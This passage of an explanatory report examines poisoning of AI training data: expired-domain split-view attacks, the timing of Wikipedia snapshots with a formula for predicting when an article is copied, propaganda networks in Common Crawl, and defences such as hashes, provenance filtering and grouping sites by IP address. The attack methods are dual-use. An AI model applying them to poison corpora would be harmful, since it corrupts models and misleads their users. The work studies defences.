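| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 | Added after the team's warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 | Added after the team's warning |
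| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 | No |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 | Added after the team's warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given | Added after the team's warning |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 | Added after the team's warning |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 | No |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 | Yes |
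| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 | Yes |

Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains that hosted 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had expired in that time.

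An attack on an old dataset matters only if people still download it. The team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the team's domains and those images made up at least half of the visitor's requests. They found over 800 downloads they could have poisoned. The server answered every request with a "not found" message, so nobody received a planted image.

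In a separate test on their own computers, the team trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing images that an attacker could have bought. They replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target pictures. In a second version of the attack, a safety filter wrongly labeled nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

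Most large text corpora, including Common Crawl and FineWeb, distribute the text itself, so a user who downloads one today receives what the crawler saw. Lapsed domains are still useful to an attacker, because links to the old owner's pages may lead the next crawl to collect the new owner's. A provider that keeps a list of trusted domains therefore needs to include dates, since a domain becomes a different source when it is sold.

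### A search for real cases

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed owners and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. Many images change and many domains are sold for harmless reasons, so the two signs together are far more informative than either alone.

They started with CC3M, for which they had the original images. When they compared how the images looked, one of the domains with more than ten images fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. Comparing the files exactly produced two more candidates, but in both cases the original owner had renewed a lapsed registration, and the images were the same pictures saved in a different form.

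LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers compared numerical summaries of the images from the dataset's release with summaries of the images they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, about 183 million images (45% of the dataset) had changed, across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Some were for sale and others still belonged to their original owners, but the researchers found nothing malicious.

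This is reasonable evidence that nobody had poisoned these datasets on a large scale by 2022. It is weaker evidence against small attacks, since the team inspected only about one in a thousand of the changed domains in LAION-400M. It also covers only image datasets, but the method should work for text too, because a provider with dated crawl records could compare a page's content before and after its domain changed owners.

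### Timing an edit to a Wikipedia snapshot

An attacker can carry out frontrunning poisoning without controlling a domain. The attacker's edit only has to be in place when Wikipedia's snapshot program copies the article, because makers of training corpora use these snapshots rather than the live site.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can predict the moment of copying. Work on the English snapshot begins on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. Several programs run in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, at about the same speed every time. The time at which a program will copy article i is therefore roughly

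t(i) ≈ t(0) + [t′(i) − t′(0)],

where t(0) is the start of the current snapshot, and t′(0) and t′(i) are the start of the previous one and the time at which it reached the article. If the previous snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 09:40, and the next also begins at midnight, the attacker should expect the program at about 09:40.

Wikipedia does not publish t′(i), the time when the old snapshot captured article i, but anyone can estimate it from the public edit history. It falls between the last edit in the snapshot and the first edit missing from it, and articles just before and after it in the queue narrow the range further. The team estimated that an attacker could come within an hour of the true time on average, and about 32% of the edits that volunteers undo last longer than that.

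The researchers then calculated what share of malicious edits a snapshot would capture if an attacker made one per article at the best moment. They counted an edit only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and was still there at the latest possible time. By this strict count, the English snapshot would capture 6.5% of the edits. Of 35 other Wikipedias, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their copying times are easier to predict.

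The 6.5% figure is best read as a success rate per edit, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks vandals, so nobody could edit every article in a day. An attacker would need to make about 3,850 edits (250 / 0.065) to have 250 captured, far fewer than the 190,000 attempts that random blog comments would require. Even so, several thousand malicious edits around a snapshot date would probably attract attention.

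The importance of the captured edits depends on how much of a corpus comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model. It also reports that a gibberish attack survived later training when poison made up 0.001% of the data. If 6.5% of the Wikipedia portion were poison, the poison would make up 0.28% of the corpus, 280 times that level. In the newer Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents, so the same calculation gives 0.004%. Both results overstate the poisoned share of the text, since an edit usually changes a few sentences rather than the whole article.

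Wikipedia could defend itself by lengthening the time an edit must survive to enter a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism takes about 2.5 hours to detect on average, so a randomly timed edit would be present when its article was copied only about 10% of the time (2.5 / 24). An attacker with many accounts could improve these odds by restoring the edit each time a volunteer removed it.

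A second option is to hold the finished snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the number left in the snapshot by a factor of five. Neither method would help much with little-read articles, languages with few moderators, or edits subtle enough to look correct to a human reader.

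### Checking files against a hash

Split-view poisoning has a more complete remedy, at least in principle. When the maker of a dataset first looks at a file, it can compute a cryptographic hash and publish it beside the web address. SHA-256, the usual function, turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives them too. Three tiny text files show how sensitive it is:

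| Contents of the file | First eight digits of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba |
| hello, followed by a line break | 5891b5b5 |
| Hello | 185f8db3 |

Suppose the maker saw the first file and published its hash. A user who later downloads the second file computes a hash beginning 5891b5b5, finds that it does not match, and discards the file, although the two look identical on a screen. The user would also discard an attacker's replacement, because it would fail the same check. The user cannot tell from the hash whether a change was malicious or how large it was.

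Images often change in this harmless way. When a website saves a photograph again with stronger compression or at a smaller size, the file's bytes change even if the picture looks the same. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who enforced the hash check would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

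A perceptual hash, which summarises how an image looks, tolerates small changes and would preserve more of the dataset. COYO-700M includes such hashes. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the check provides little security.

Carlini and colleagues warned the makers of the datasets, who then added SHA-256 hashes to six of them: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists in the table. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. Users do not always run such checks. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them.

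When the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024, its reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. They added that dataset makers have reason to leave the checks optional, because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Both points seem right, since the flaw was basic and fixing it makes some users lose most of their data.

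Anyone who can alter a list of hashes can replace the hashes themselves. Digital signatures address this problem. C2PA is an industry group that sets standards for recording the origin of media. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how a dataset's maker can put the hash in a Content Credential, a signed record that accompanies a file. One credential can cover a dataset of many files. A valid signature rules out tampering after the maker signed, but it doesn't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the maker collected it, which is the more likely problem with text from the open web.

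### Pages with no trusted original

Official advice follows much of this research. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, sets out different measures for three kinds of dataset:

- Makers of curated lists, such as LAION's, should attach a hash to every item and regularly download the items again to look for changes. They should remove or flag anything that has changed. Users should check the hashes and discard files that do not match.
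- Collectors of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia, should randomise the order of their snapshots or freeze edits for long enough to review them.
- Users of crawled web pages should rely on consensus, for example by trusting a caption for an image only if the pair appears on many different sites.

The guidance also recommends a signed database that records where data came from and lets users add entries but not change old ones. However, it calls judgements about which domains to trust for crawled pages "ad-hoc and insufficient". It advises organisations without the resources to check crawled data not to use it until better infrastructure exists.

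Carlini and colleagues raise this serious objection to relying on domains. A hash is useful when somebody has inspected the original, but nobody has inspected most of the pages in a crawl. Common Crawl's checksums can prove that a corpus contains what the crawler received, but not that the content was free of poison when the crawler received it.

Using consensus to test text works against an attacker who controls a few sites, but propagandists deliberately republish the same story on many sites. The 3.1 million documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media would do well on such a test, while an accurate page on the history of a village might appear only once. Deduplication also removes the repetition that a consensus test would count as evidence.

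Comparing captures over time is more promising. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new comments or other visitor contributions appear between one crawl and the next. A provider could examine these pages more closely or wait for a later crawl before using the new text. Deciding which changes are suspicious is difficult because no single rate of change is normal for all pages. A news site's front page may be entirely different every hour, and a busy blog gains comments every day.

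Some poison changes recognisably between captures. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code for crawlers to collect. Common Crawl captured its feed 14 times in the first half of 2026 and received a different document each time. The study also followed crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. One tarpit produced 495 distinct documents in 511 captures, but another produced only 55 in 179. A rule that flagged pages with constantly changing text would therefore have caught Poison Fountain and the first tarpit much more reliably than the second. It would also have flagged many ordinary front pages.

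### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Lists of domains are most useful against sites that researchers have already identified. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, checked how much material from several known influence operations had entered Common Crawl. The best-documented operation was Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in very large quantities. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

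The site's robots.txt file points crawlers to a sitemap, a directory of its pages, so they can find the pages without following links. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl visited more often because the domain had become more valuable to its crawler, which fits the crawler's preference for well-linked domains. The English-language site had been growing since 2023, so people who compile domain lists had about a year to notice it before Common Crawl archived much of its content.

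Even 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds about two billion every month. DFRLab still concludes that they will almost certainly skew future models' output about Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because the only large model suited to its method, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B Base, has training data that ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

The group instead used the model to study older material. They entered the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model produced a nearly word-for-word copy of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

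The result was different for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites in 2023, but the model reproduced none of the articles that DFRLab tried. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them, since a model is much more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in its training data. The test can therefore show that an article was probably in the training data, but not that it was absent.

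Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, had accidentally kept most of its article text out of Common Crawl, because its sites load articles with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run. DFRLab opened several of the archived pages and found no article text. Press releases on the same sites loaded without scripts, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq war almost word for word.

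A provider cannot learn how much propaganda it holds by counting a domain's entries in the index, because some entries contain no propaganda. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore downloaded and checked every capture. Its team had found eight public addresses that, according to users of the tools, served generated text to crawlers. All 704 verified captures came from three of them. The other five had none, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers and loading the text by script.

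DFRLab also cautions that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not mean any particular developer used it, and that the model it tested was about two generations behind the leading systems. It expects the risk to be greatest for smaller developers and makers of open models, who are more likely to use public crawls with little filtering.

### Whether domain lists count the right pages

The audit covered only the raw archive, so it doesn't show whether propaganda survives a corpus maker's filters. Brandizzi, who has worked on data collection for language models, tried to find out in *The Digital Poisoners*. He listed 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network and searched for them in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents dating from 2013 to 2024. He found 3,783 matching documents for 2013, 879,992 for 2020 and 1,966,501 for 2024.

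Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia. The domains supplied 2 documents per million in its low-quality part and 30 per million (21,998 documents) in its high-quality part. He suggests that the quality filters do poorly at identifying subtle propaganda.

There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers measure the Pravda network. He describes the growth since 2013 as fivefold, but his counts rise more than 500-fold. DFRLab dates the growth of the English-language site from 2023, so the network is unlikely to have supplied 880,000 documents in 2020. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and ordinary newspapers use it in their names, including Ukrainska Pravda, an independent Ukrainian news site. More than two-thirds of his documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, as one would expect if the list included such papers.

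Brandizzi's footnotes support this. He classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda and acknowledged that the domains also carry legitimate news. If the same percentage applied to the high-quality part of Nemotron, about 590 of the 21,998 documents there would be hardcore propaganda. The higher rate in that part might then mean only that quality filters favour journalism. He also left English out of his language analysis for lack of computing power, so his results cannot be compared directly with DFRLab's.

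His search is still a useful warning that a corpus maker who deleted everything on the list might remove a large part of their Ukrainian journalism while trying to remove Russian propaganda. A domain list needs a reason and a date for each entry, and somebody has to read a sample of the pages before deleting them.

### Text that a domain list misses

An accurate list would also miss much, including most of the copied Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues found. Press releases spread similarly, because many unrelated sites print them.

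Blocklists also miss new domains, but this gap is less serious because the crawler collects little from sites that nobody links to. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain gets its existing links, and the domain will not be on a blocklist if its previous owner ran an honest site. A record of when domains changed hands would help more here than a longer blocklist.

Lists can also be too broad. One of the three sources of generated text in *Anti-AI in the Wild* was a tarpit on a blogger's own website. A provider that blocked the whole domain would lose the blogger's writing, which it could keep by blocking only the tarpit's URLs. The full URL is therefore worth recording even for a provider that makes most of its decisions by domain.

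Poison Fountain creates a different difficulty, because owners of other websites can set their servers to pass crawlers' requests to its feed, so the faulty text arrives under their domains. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found no such pages in Common Crawl, but it could check only sites whose owners had announced what they were doing.

### Sites that publish visitors' text

Comments are the hardest case for this view. When a stranger posts a poisoned comment on the gardening site, the page and domain in the crawl record both identify the gardener. Blocking the domain would penalize the gardener and discard good text, but trusting it would let the comment into the corpus.

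Graf and colleagues propose "provenance-aware filtering" as one response. The provider would assess a page by who can write on it, rather than by whether its domain is good or bad. It would flag pages that accept contributions without an account, or give them less weight in training. This information is often in the page's HTML, so the provider would not need to know who posted anything.

A developer would hardly notice losing the text that the rule affects. It makes up about 0.8% of the crawl (0.034 × 0.23), if the team's counts of pages with comments and of pages open to anonymous posting describe the same kind of page.

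The loss would be uneven, however. WordPress accepts anonymous comments in the default settings that Graf and colleagues tested, and a hobbyist or village club is less likely to change those settings than a large publisher with its own login system. The rule would therefore tend to penalise small, open sites for a weakness that nobody has exploited on most of them. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for poisoned image and text data, similarly warns that filters may remove legitimate data at different rates from different sources and so change what the remaining corpus represents. It adds that removing data should not count as proof that its contributor meant harm.

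A penalty would also give website owners a reason to close their comments or require accounts. Some might welcome this, since logins and posting limits also reduce spam. Graf and colleagues recommend both. Other owners may not care whether their pages end up in a training corpus, in which case the penalty would not change their sites.

Giving these pages less weight would keep more of the honest articles than deleting the pages, but it would also let in more of the poisoned ones. If a provider included each page with a probability of one half, it would lose about half of the honest articles and still admit about half of the poisoned ones. Filtering the comments separately from the article would be more precise, but the provider would then have to record the source of each passage, because a single web address per document doesn't distinguish the author's text from visitors' comments.

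## The case for tracing servers by IP address

Domains are cheap, so one operator can run hundreds of them. A provider that records the domain of every page but reviews domains one at a time then sees hundreds of small sources instead of one large one. People who favour tracing servers think crawl data can correct this, because the crawl record includes the address of the server that delivered each page. Operators often run many sites from a few machines to save money and effort, so shared servers can reveal a group of domains run by the same operator.

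Research on spam supports this reasoning, though much of it is old. Marginalia's *On Link Farms*, by the maker of an independent search engine, describes operators who buy expiring domains and fill them with links. Their preference for the cheapest names suggests that they register many. Virus Bulletin's *57% of spam scam sites hosted in US* (2007) reports that researchers in San Diego followed the links in over a million spam emails, grouped the sites by comparing screenshots, and found that the vast majority of scams used a single server each.

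*Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (2005) describes a case closer to training data. While studying how web pages change over time, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork found a large number of spam pages that software had assembled from grammatically correct German sentences. A filter that checked the grammar of each sentence would have found nothing wrong, but the pages were all on a handful of servers in Germany.

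### From one French-language site to 193

The Pravda network is a much better documented example. VIGINUM, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, investigated it between September and December 2023 and exposed it in *Portal Kombat* (2024).

The investigation started with pravda-fr, a site that published pro-Kremlin material in French. Four sites with similar names did the same in German, Polish, Spanish and English. All five had the same page structure, design and outgoing links, and VIGINUM traced them to one server address, 178.21.15.85. The address belongs to AS49352, a network operated by the Russian company Reg.ru. In less than three months the five sites published 152,464 articles, all copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, often using machine translation.

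VIGINUM's analysts had seen a similar design before, on sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. Most of these sites had names like kherson-news.ru. Their source code had the letters "ZOV" where the logo would go, and the analysts found 41 sites with this string. A shared favicon (the small icon shown on a browser tab) and similar IP addresses tied the 41 to the first five. The 41 ran on 178.21.15.41, 178.21.15.42 and 178.21.15.183, which differ from the address of the five only in the last number.

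VIGINUM had used the neighbouring addresses to find 178.21.15.85, which it calls the "real" address of the Pravda sites. The word "real" suggests that an ordinary lookup gave a different address. A server that hosts several sites uses the host name in the visitor's request to select which one to deliver. The analysts therefore sent a request for pravda-fr to each of the 255 addresses beginning with 178.21.15, and the server at 178.21.15.85 delivered the site.

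VIGINUM then used the addresses of the Pravda sites to identify 147 more portals, the oldest dating from 2013, which brought the total to 193.

| Group | Sites | Registered | How VIGINUM found them | What else connected them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda sites for Western readers | 5 | February and June 2023 | Content and similar names | Server address, design, page structure, links |
| Sites for Ukrainian towns | 41 | April to December 2022 | Design and a string in the source code | Icon, neighbouring addresses, AS |
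| Older local news portals | 147 | 2013 to 2023 | Server addresses | Design, sections, types of outgoing link |

VIGINUM began its inquiry with content. The server evidence became useful only once the analysts had a site they distrusted, and it then extended the inquiry from 46 sites to 193.

An IP address alone would not have justified adding a site to the network. Reg.ru has other customers, so an address in AS49352 is weak evidence, and even a single server may hold unrelated sites. VIGINUM also relied on shared designs and links. The registration times it lists are persuasive too, because unrelated customers of one hosting company would hardly register so many sites so close together. Somebody registered 16 of the 41 sites for Ukrainian towns within two seconds on 3 April 2022, and 25 of the older portals within about four minutes on 2 December 2013.

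This evidence has two weaknesses. VIGINUM could not recover the registration history of many of the older Ukrainian sites and had to estimate their dates. It also does not say how many unrelated sites it found at the same addresses and rejected, so the error rate of the address search is unknown.

The 147 older portals are perhaps the best argument for tracing servers. They mainly reported on sport, festivals and local institutions, with political articles mixed in among hundreds of others. A reviewer who read a few pages from one of them would probably have thought it was an ordinary local news site. VIGINUM found that the network's activity changed the day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A provider that knew which sites belonged together would then have had a reason to recheck them all. Deleting the whole group would remove some harmless football reports, but the sites copied everything,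 so the originals would often be available elsewhere.

### From the servers to a company

VIGINUM said with high confidence that the Pravda sites and the 41 sites for Ukrainian towns belonged to the same digital infrastructure. The IP addresses did not show who ran the machines in that infrastructure.

In a second part of the report, also from February 2024, VIGINUM named TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The evidence came from web pages. Archived copies of some older portals showed TigerWeb's logo in the footer, after the Russian words for "development and technical support". Even older copies gave an email address belonging to the company's head. TigerWeb's website listed cities where it offered services, and the entry for Luhansk linked to a page whose address included the name of one of the 41 sites.

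VIGINUM thought that TigerWeb might be a contractor for an unidentified operator, but it did not establish whether anyone had hired the company.

A year later, *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*, a joint investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, also identified TigerWeb, using partly different evidence. It found the same Google AdSense code on TigerWeb's website and on fourteen news sites. A shared code is better evidence of common control than a shared server, because the code identifies the account that receives the advertising revenue, and an operator has little reason to use a stranger's.

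Records from 2015 also showed TigerWeb's website and one of the news portals at the same IP address. The investigators then ran a script across all of Reg.ru's known address ranges and collected the security certificates, which list the domains a server may deliver. Four certificates named TigerWeb. They show that TigerWeb used servers at Reg.ru, as the Pravda sites did, but many other companies would have done so too.

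The shared address from 2015 is a good reason to keep dated records. Old crawl records may still contain an address that a site has since left, if the crawler visited the site while it used that address.

### Running the method on crawl records

A provider could not repeat the whole investigation with crawl data. The crawl record contains only the address that delivered the page, so testing 255 neighbouring addresses would require new requests to live servers. Most of the other steps could start from the archive:

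1. Extract every pair of host and server address. Common Crawl's script does this and counts how often each pair occurs. With the robots.txt shortcut that Nagel described to AlexAR, one machine could finish the job in less than a day.
2. Look up the AS of each address, to see whether neighbouring addresses belong to the same network operator.
3. Set aside addresses that deliver many unrelated sites, such as those of CDNs and cheap shared hosting.
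4. Collect other features of each site. The stored HTML contains the template and any advertising or analytics codes. The stored response headers may contain an ETag, a label that a server attaches to a version of a file. VIGINUM noticed the same ETag at nine or more of the network's addresses. Icons and registration times would usually have to come from outside the archive.
5. Join sites that share several unusual features.
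6. Send each group to a person, who reads a sample of the pages before anyone removes them.

The fifth step requires several matching features because a crawl contains so many pairs of sites. Common Crawl's February 2026 archive covers 37.1 million registered domains, which form about 690 trillion pairs. Suppose that two unrelated sites have a 1 in 100,000 chance of agreeing on any one feature, and that the features are independent. A rule that required one matching feature would join about 7 billion unrelated pairs. With two features the number falls to about 69,000, and with three to less than one.

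Real features are not independent, however. Customers of one hosting company often use its website builder, and their sites may share a template and a default icon as well as a server. A real search would therefore produce more false matches than calculated here, so the sixth step is necessary.

An invented example shows how the rule works. Suppose that a crawl includes these six domains:

| Domain | Server address | AS | Sites at this address | Icon | Template | Registered |
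|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eastvale-news.example | 198.51.100.20 | 64500 | 3 | Blue star | P | 3 March 2025, 10:14 |
| westvale-news.example | 198.51.100.20 | 64500 | 3 | Blue star | P | 3 March 2025, 10:14 |
| vale-chess.example | 198.51.100.20 | 64500 | 3 | Knight | Q | 9 June 2011, 18:40 |
| harbour-today.example | 198.51.100.21 | 64500 | 1 | Blue star | P | 3 March 2025, 10:14 |
| southvale-news.example | 203.0.113.9 | 64510 | 18,000 | Blue star | P | 3 March 2025, 10:14 |
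| vale-bakery.example | 203.0.113.9 | 64510 | 18,000 | Loaf | R | 2 May 2019, 09:05 |

The provider compares each site's server address, icon, template and minute of registration. It treats neighbouring addresses in the same autonomous system as a match, and ignores any feature value that more than 500 sites share. It links two sites if at least three of the four features match.

The Eastvale and Westvale sites match on IP address, icon, template and registration time. So does the harbour site, whose address is next to theirs and therefore counts as a match. The Southvale site shares a server with 18,000 others, so the rule ignores its address, but its icon, template and registration time still place it in the group. The rule excludes the chess club, which shares only a server with the Eastvale and Westvale sites, and the bakery, which shares only the ignored address with the Southvale site.

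The result is a group of four news sites. Grouping sites by exact address alone would have put the chess club with two of them, missed the harbour site, and put the Southvale site with the bakery and thousands of unrelated sites. To find the Southvale site, the provider must compare icons and templates across the whole crawl, because a search limited to suspicious servers would miss it.

Suppose each of the four news sites has 900 pages in the crawl, and the provider reviews every source with more than 2,000. None of the sites would qualify for review separately, but counted as one source they have 3,600 pages and would qualify.

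### What a provider could do with a group

The procedure finds sites under common management, but membership of a group is not evidence of poisoning, so somebody still has to judge the content. A publisher with forty local newspapers, or a chain of dental practices, may run all its sites from one server, with one template, on domains it registered in a single afternoon.

A group of domains becomes much more useful once a provider has found one poisoned page in it. An operator with 193 domains could place 250 poisoned documents by putting one or two on each, too few to detect by counting documents per domain. With the group, the provider would know where to look for the rest.

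It would also make text filters more useful. In the earlier illustration, a filter that wrongly flagged one clean page in a thousand produced only 1 correct flag in 12,600 across a whole crawl. Suppose the same 250 poisoned pages all belong to a group of 100,000 pages. The filter would flag about 238 of them and about 100 clean pages, so roughly seven in ten flags would be correct. One person could read all the flagged pages in a day. This advantage disappears if the attacker posts comments on other people's sites.

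Watching a known server's IP address can also reveal domains too new for any blocklist. In August 2024, DFRLab found 21 new domains for Ukrainian cities at 178.21.15.41, one of the addresses VIGINUM had published six months earlier. A list of VIGINUM's 193 domains would have missed all of them, but a provider watching the address could have flagged each one on the crawler's first visit.

Watching that address would not have caught the network's newer pages for Western readers. By late 2024 these were on subdomains of a single domain, news-pravda.com, and DFRLab recorded them at addresses that appear to belong to Cloudflare, a CDN. A domain record works better in this case because one entry covers all the subdomains. A provider that kept both kinds of record could have found both sets of pages.

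Server and template data could also correct lists compiled from domain names. Brandizzi's list of Pravda domains probably included ordinary newspapers, and DFRLab points out that the network has no links to the Russian media outlets of the same name. VIGINUM had a similar problem with five sites from November 2022. Their names were just like those of the 41 sites for Ukrainian towns, but their design and subject matter showed that they belonged with the older portals for Russian cities.

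### Whether anyone has tried this on training data

No training-data provider appears to have published a use of this method to find poisoned text, though laboratories with their own crawlers may do something similar to VIGINUM without saying so. Common Crawl has the records and the script, but it has announced no such use on its blog since mid-2025. In 2026 it released a related set of data, which gives each of 52.9 million hosts a list of 128 numbers summarising its position in the web's network of links. Common Crawl computed these numbers from hyperlinks, not server addresses, but a provider could use them as one more feature when grouping sites.

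Others have extracted server addresses from the archive for different reasons. BigBanyanTree, an initiative that teaches data processing in colleges, published *BBT CommonCrawl 2024*, a table of addresses, pages and server software from 900 randomly chosen archive files. It also gives approximate locations for many of the servers. The extraction is therefore practical even for a teaching project, but BigBanyanTree did not group the sites or look for poisoned data.

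Ciro Santilli hoped to use Common Crawl to find more of the websites that the CIA had used for covert communication. Because the index did not include server addresses, he had to search by domain name. He found none of the sites he already knew about, so his attempt is weak evidence of how well grouping sites by IP address would have worked. Similar gaps in the crawl would matter less to a provider, since a site that the crawler never visited cannot poison the corpus.

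The method has therefore proved useful in investigations of influence operations, but nobody has publicly shown that it works for cleaning a corpus. VIGINUM started from a site it already suspected and had months to examine a few hundred others. A provider that searched a whole crawl would start with tens of millions of domains and no suspect, and most of the groups it found would be ordinary businesses, such as newspaper chains and dentists.

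A provider could test the procedure fairly and inexpensively because VIGINUM published the names of all 193 sites. It could run the procedure on crawls from before February 2024 and count how many of the listed sites in the archive were grouped together. It could also count the unrelated sites in that group to estimate the error rate, which VIGINUM's report does not give.

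## The case for keeping less data about hosts and contributors

To find 193 sites this way, a provider would have to record the servers of tens of millions of other sites. In a crawl the size of Common Crawl's from February 2026, that means about 190,000 unconnected domains for every domain in the network.

The privacy concern is for the owners of those other domains. A searchable history of which server hosted which site can expose dissidents, anonymous critics and people who publish from home. A provider may need the history only for the few months it takes to clean a corpus, but a leaked copy could identify people many years later.

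Suppose a piano teacher runs two sites from a computer at home, one advertising her lessons under her own name and the other an anonymous blog about corruption on the town council. After a year she moves the blog behind a CDN. Looking up the blog's address now leads only to the CDN, but old records still show both sites at her home connection. DFRLab and CheckFirst connected TigerWeb to a news portal through a server address from 2015, the same kind of evidence, which can expose an anonymous blogger just as well as a propagandist.

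A live site's current server address is public. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, gives it to anyone who asks, because a browser needs it to load the page. An ordinary lookup covers only one named site, and it does not give the site's earlier addresses or list the other sites on the same server. The harm to the teacher comes from that history and aggregation, which the provider would be adding.

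A stronger reply is that others have already added them. Security companies sell histories of DNS records, and anyone can extract server addresses from Common Crawl's public archive with its ready-made script. AlexAR adapted that script to a faster library in about a day. One provider's restraint therefore does little to protect the teacher from a determined investigator. It does protect her from people who would type her blog's name into a free search page but would not work through archive files.

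Common Crawl could better protect anonymous writers by removing part of each server's IP address before publishing its records, but outsiders could then no longer trace poisoned pages to a server. Crawl records could plausibly expose an anonymous writer, but nobody appears to have documented a case, so the frequency of this harm is unknown.

Contributors' IP addresses are more sensitive than hosts' because they usually lead to someone's home, phone or workplace. A provider normally has none to delete, because its crawler receives them only when a site prints them on the page, as Wikipedia did for more than two decades.

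### When an IP address is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable living person. An IP address identifies a connection, so whether the GDPR covers it depends on who can link that connection to a person.

In the leading case, Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued to stop the German state from storing his IP address when he used its websites. The address was dynamic, so it could change each time he connected, and only his internet provider could match it to him. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) that such an address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. The court added that an operator may have a legitimate interest in storing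 visitors' data to protect itself against cyberattacks. An operator can therefore keep an address that counts as personal data, but needs a lawful reason to do so.

In the later *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, the CJEU had to decide whether the consultancy Deloitte had received personal data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent Deloitte comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The same dataset can therefore be personal data for the organisation that made it but not for another that receives it.

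Neither judgment decides the status of a server address in a crawl record. If the server is in a home, the reasoning in Breyer seems to apply, because an internet provider can name the subscriber. The crawler's operator would still need a legal way to obtain that name. An address at a hosting company identifies the company first, and the GDPR does not protect companies. But the crawl record pairs the address with a domain, which may contain the owner's name. A CDN's address reveals very little about the site's owner. The law is unsettled here, and a crawler cannot easily distinguish these cases when it fetches a page.

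Deleting server addresses would not free a provider from the GDPR, because the scraped pages also contain many names, opinions and contact details.

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. EDPB and EDPS (2026) argued that the proposal did not match the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

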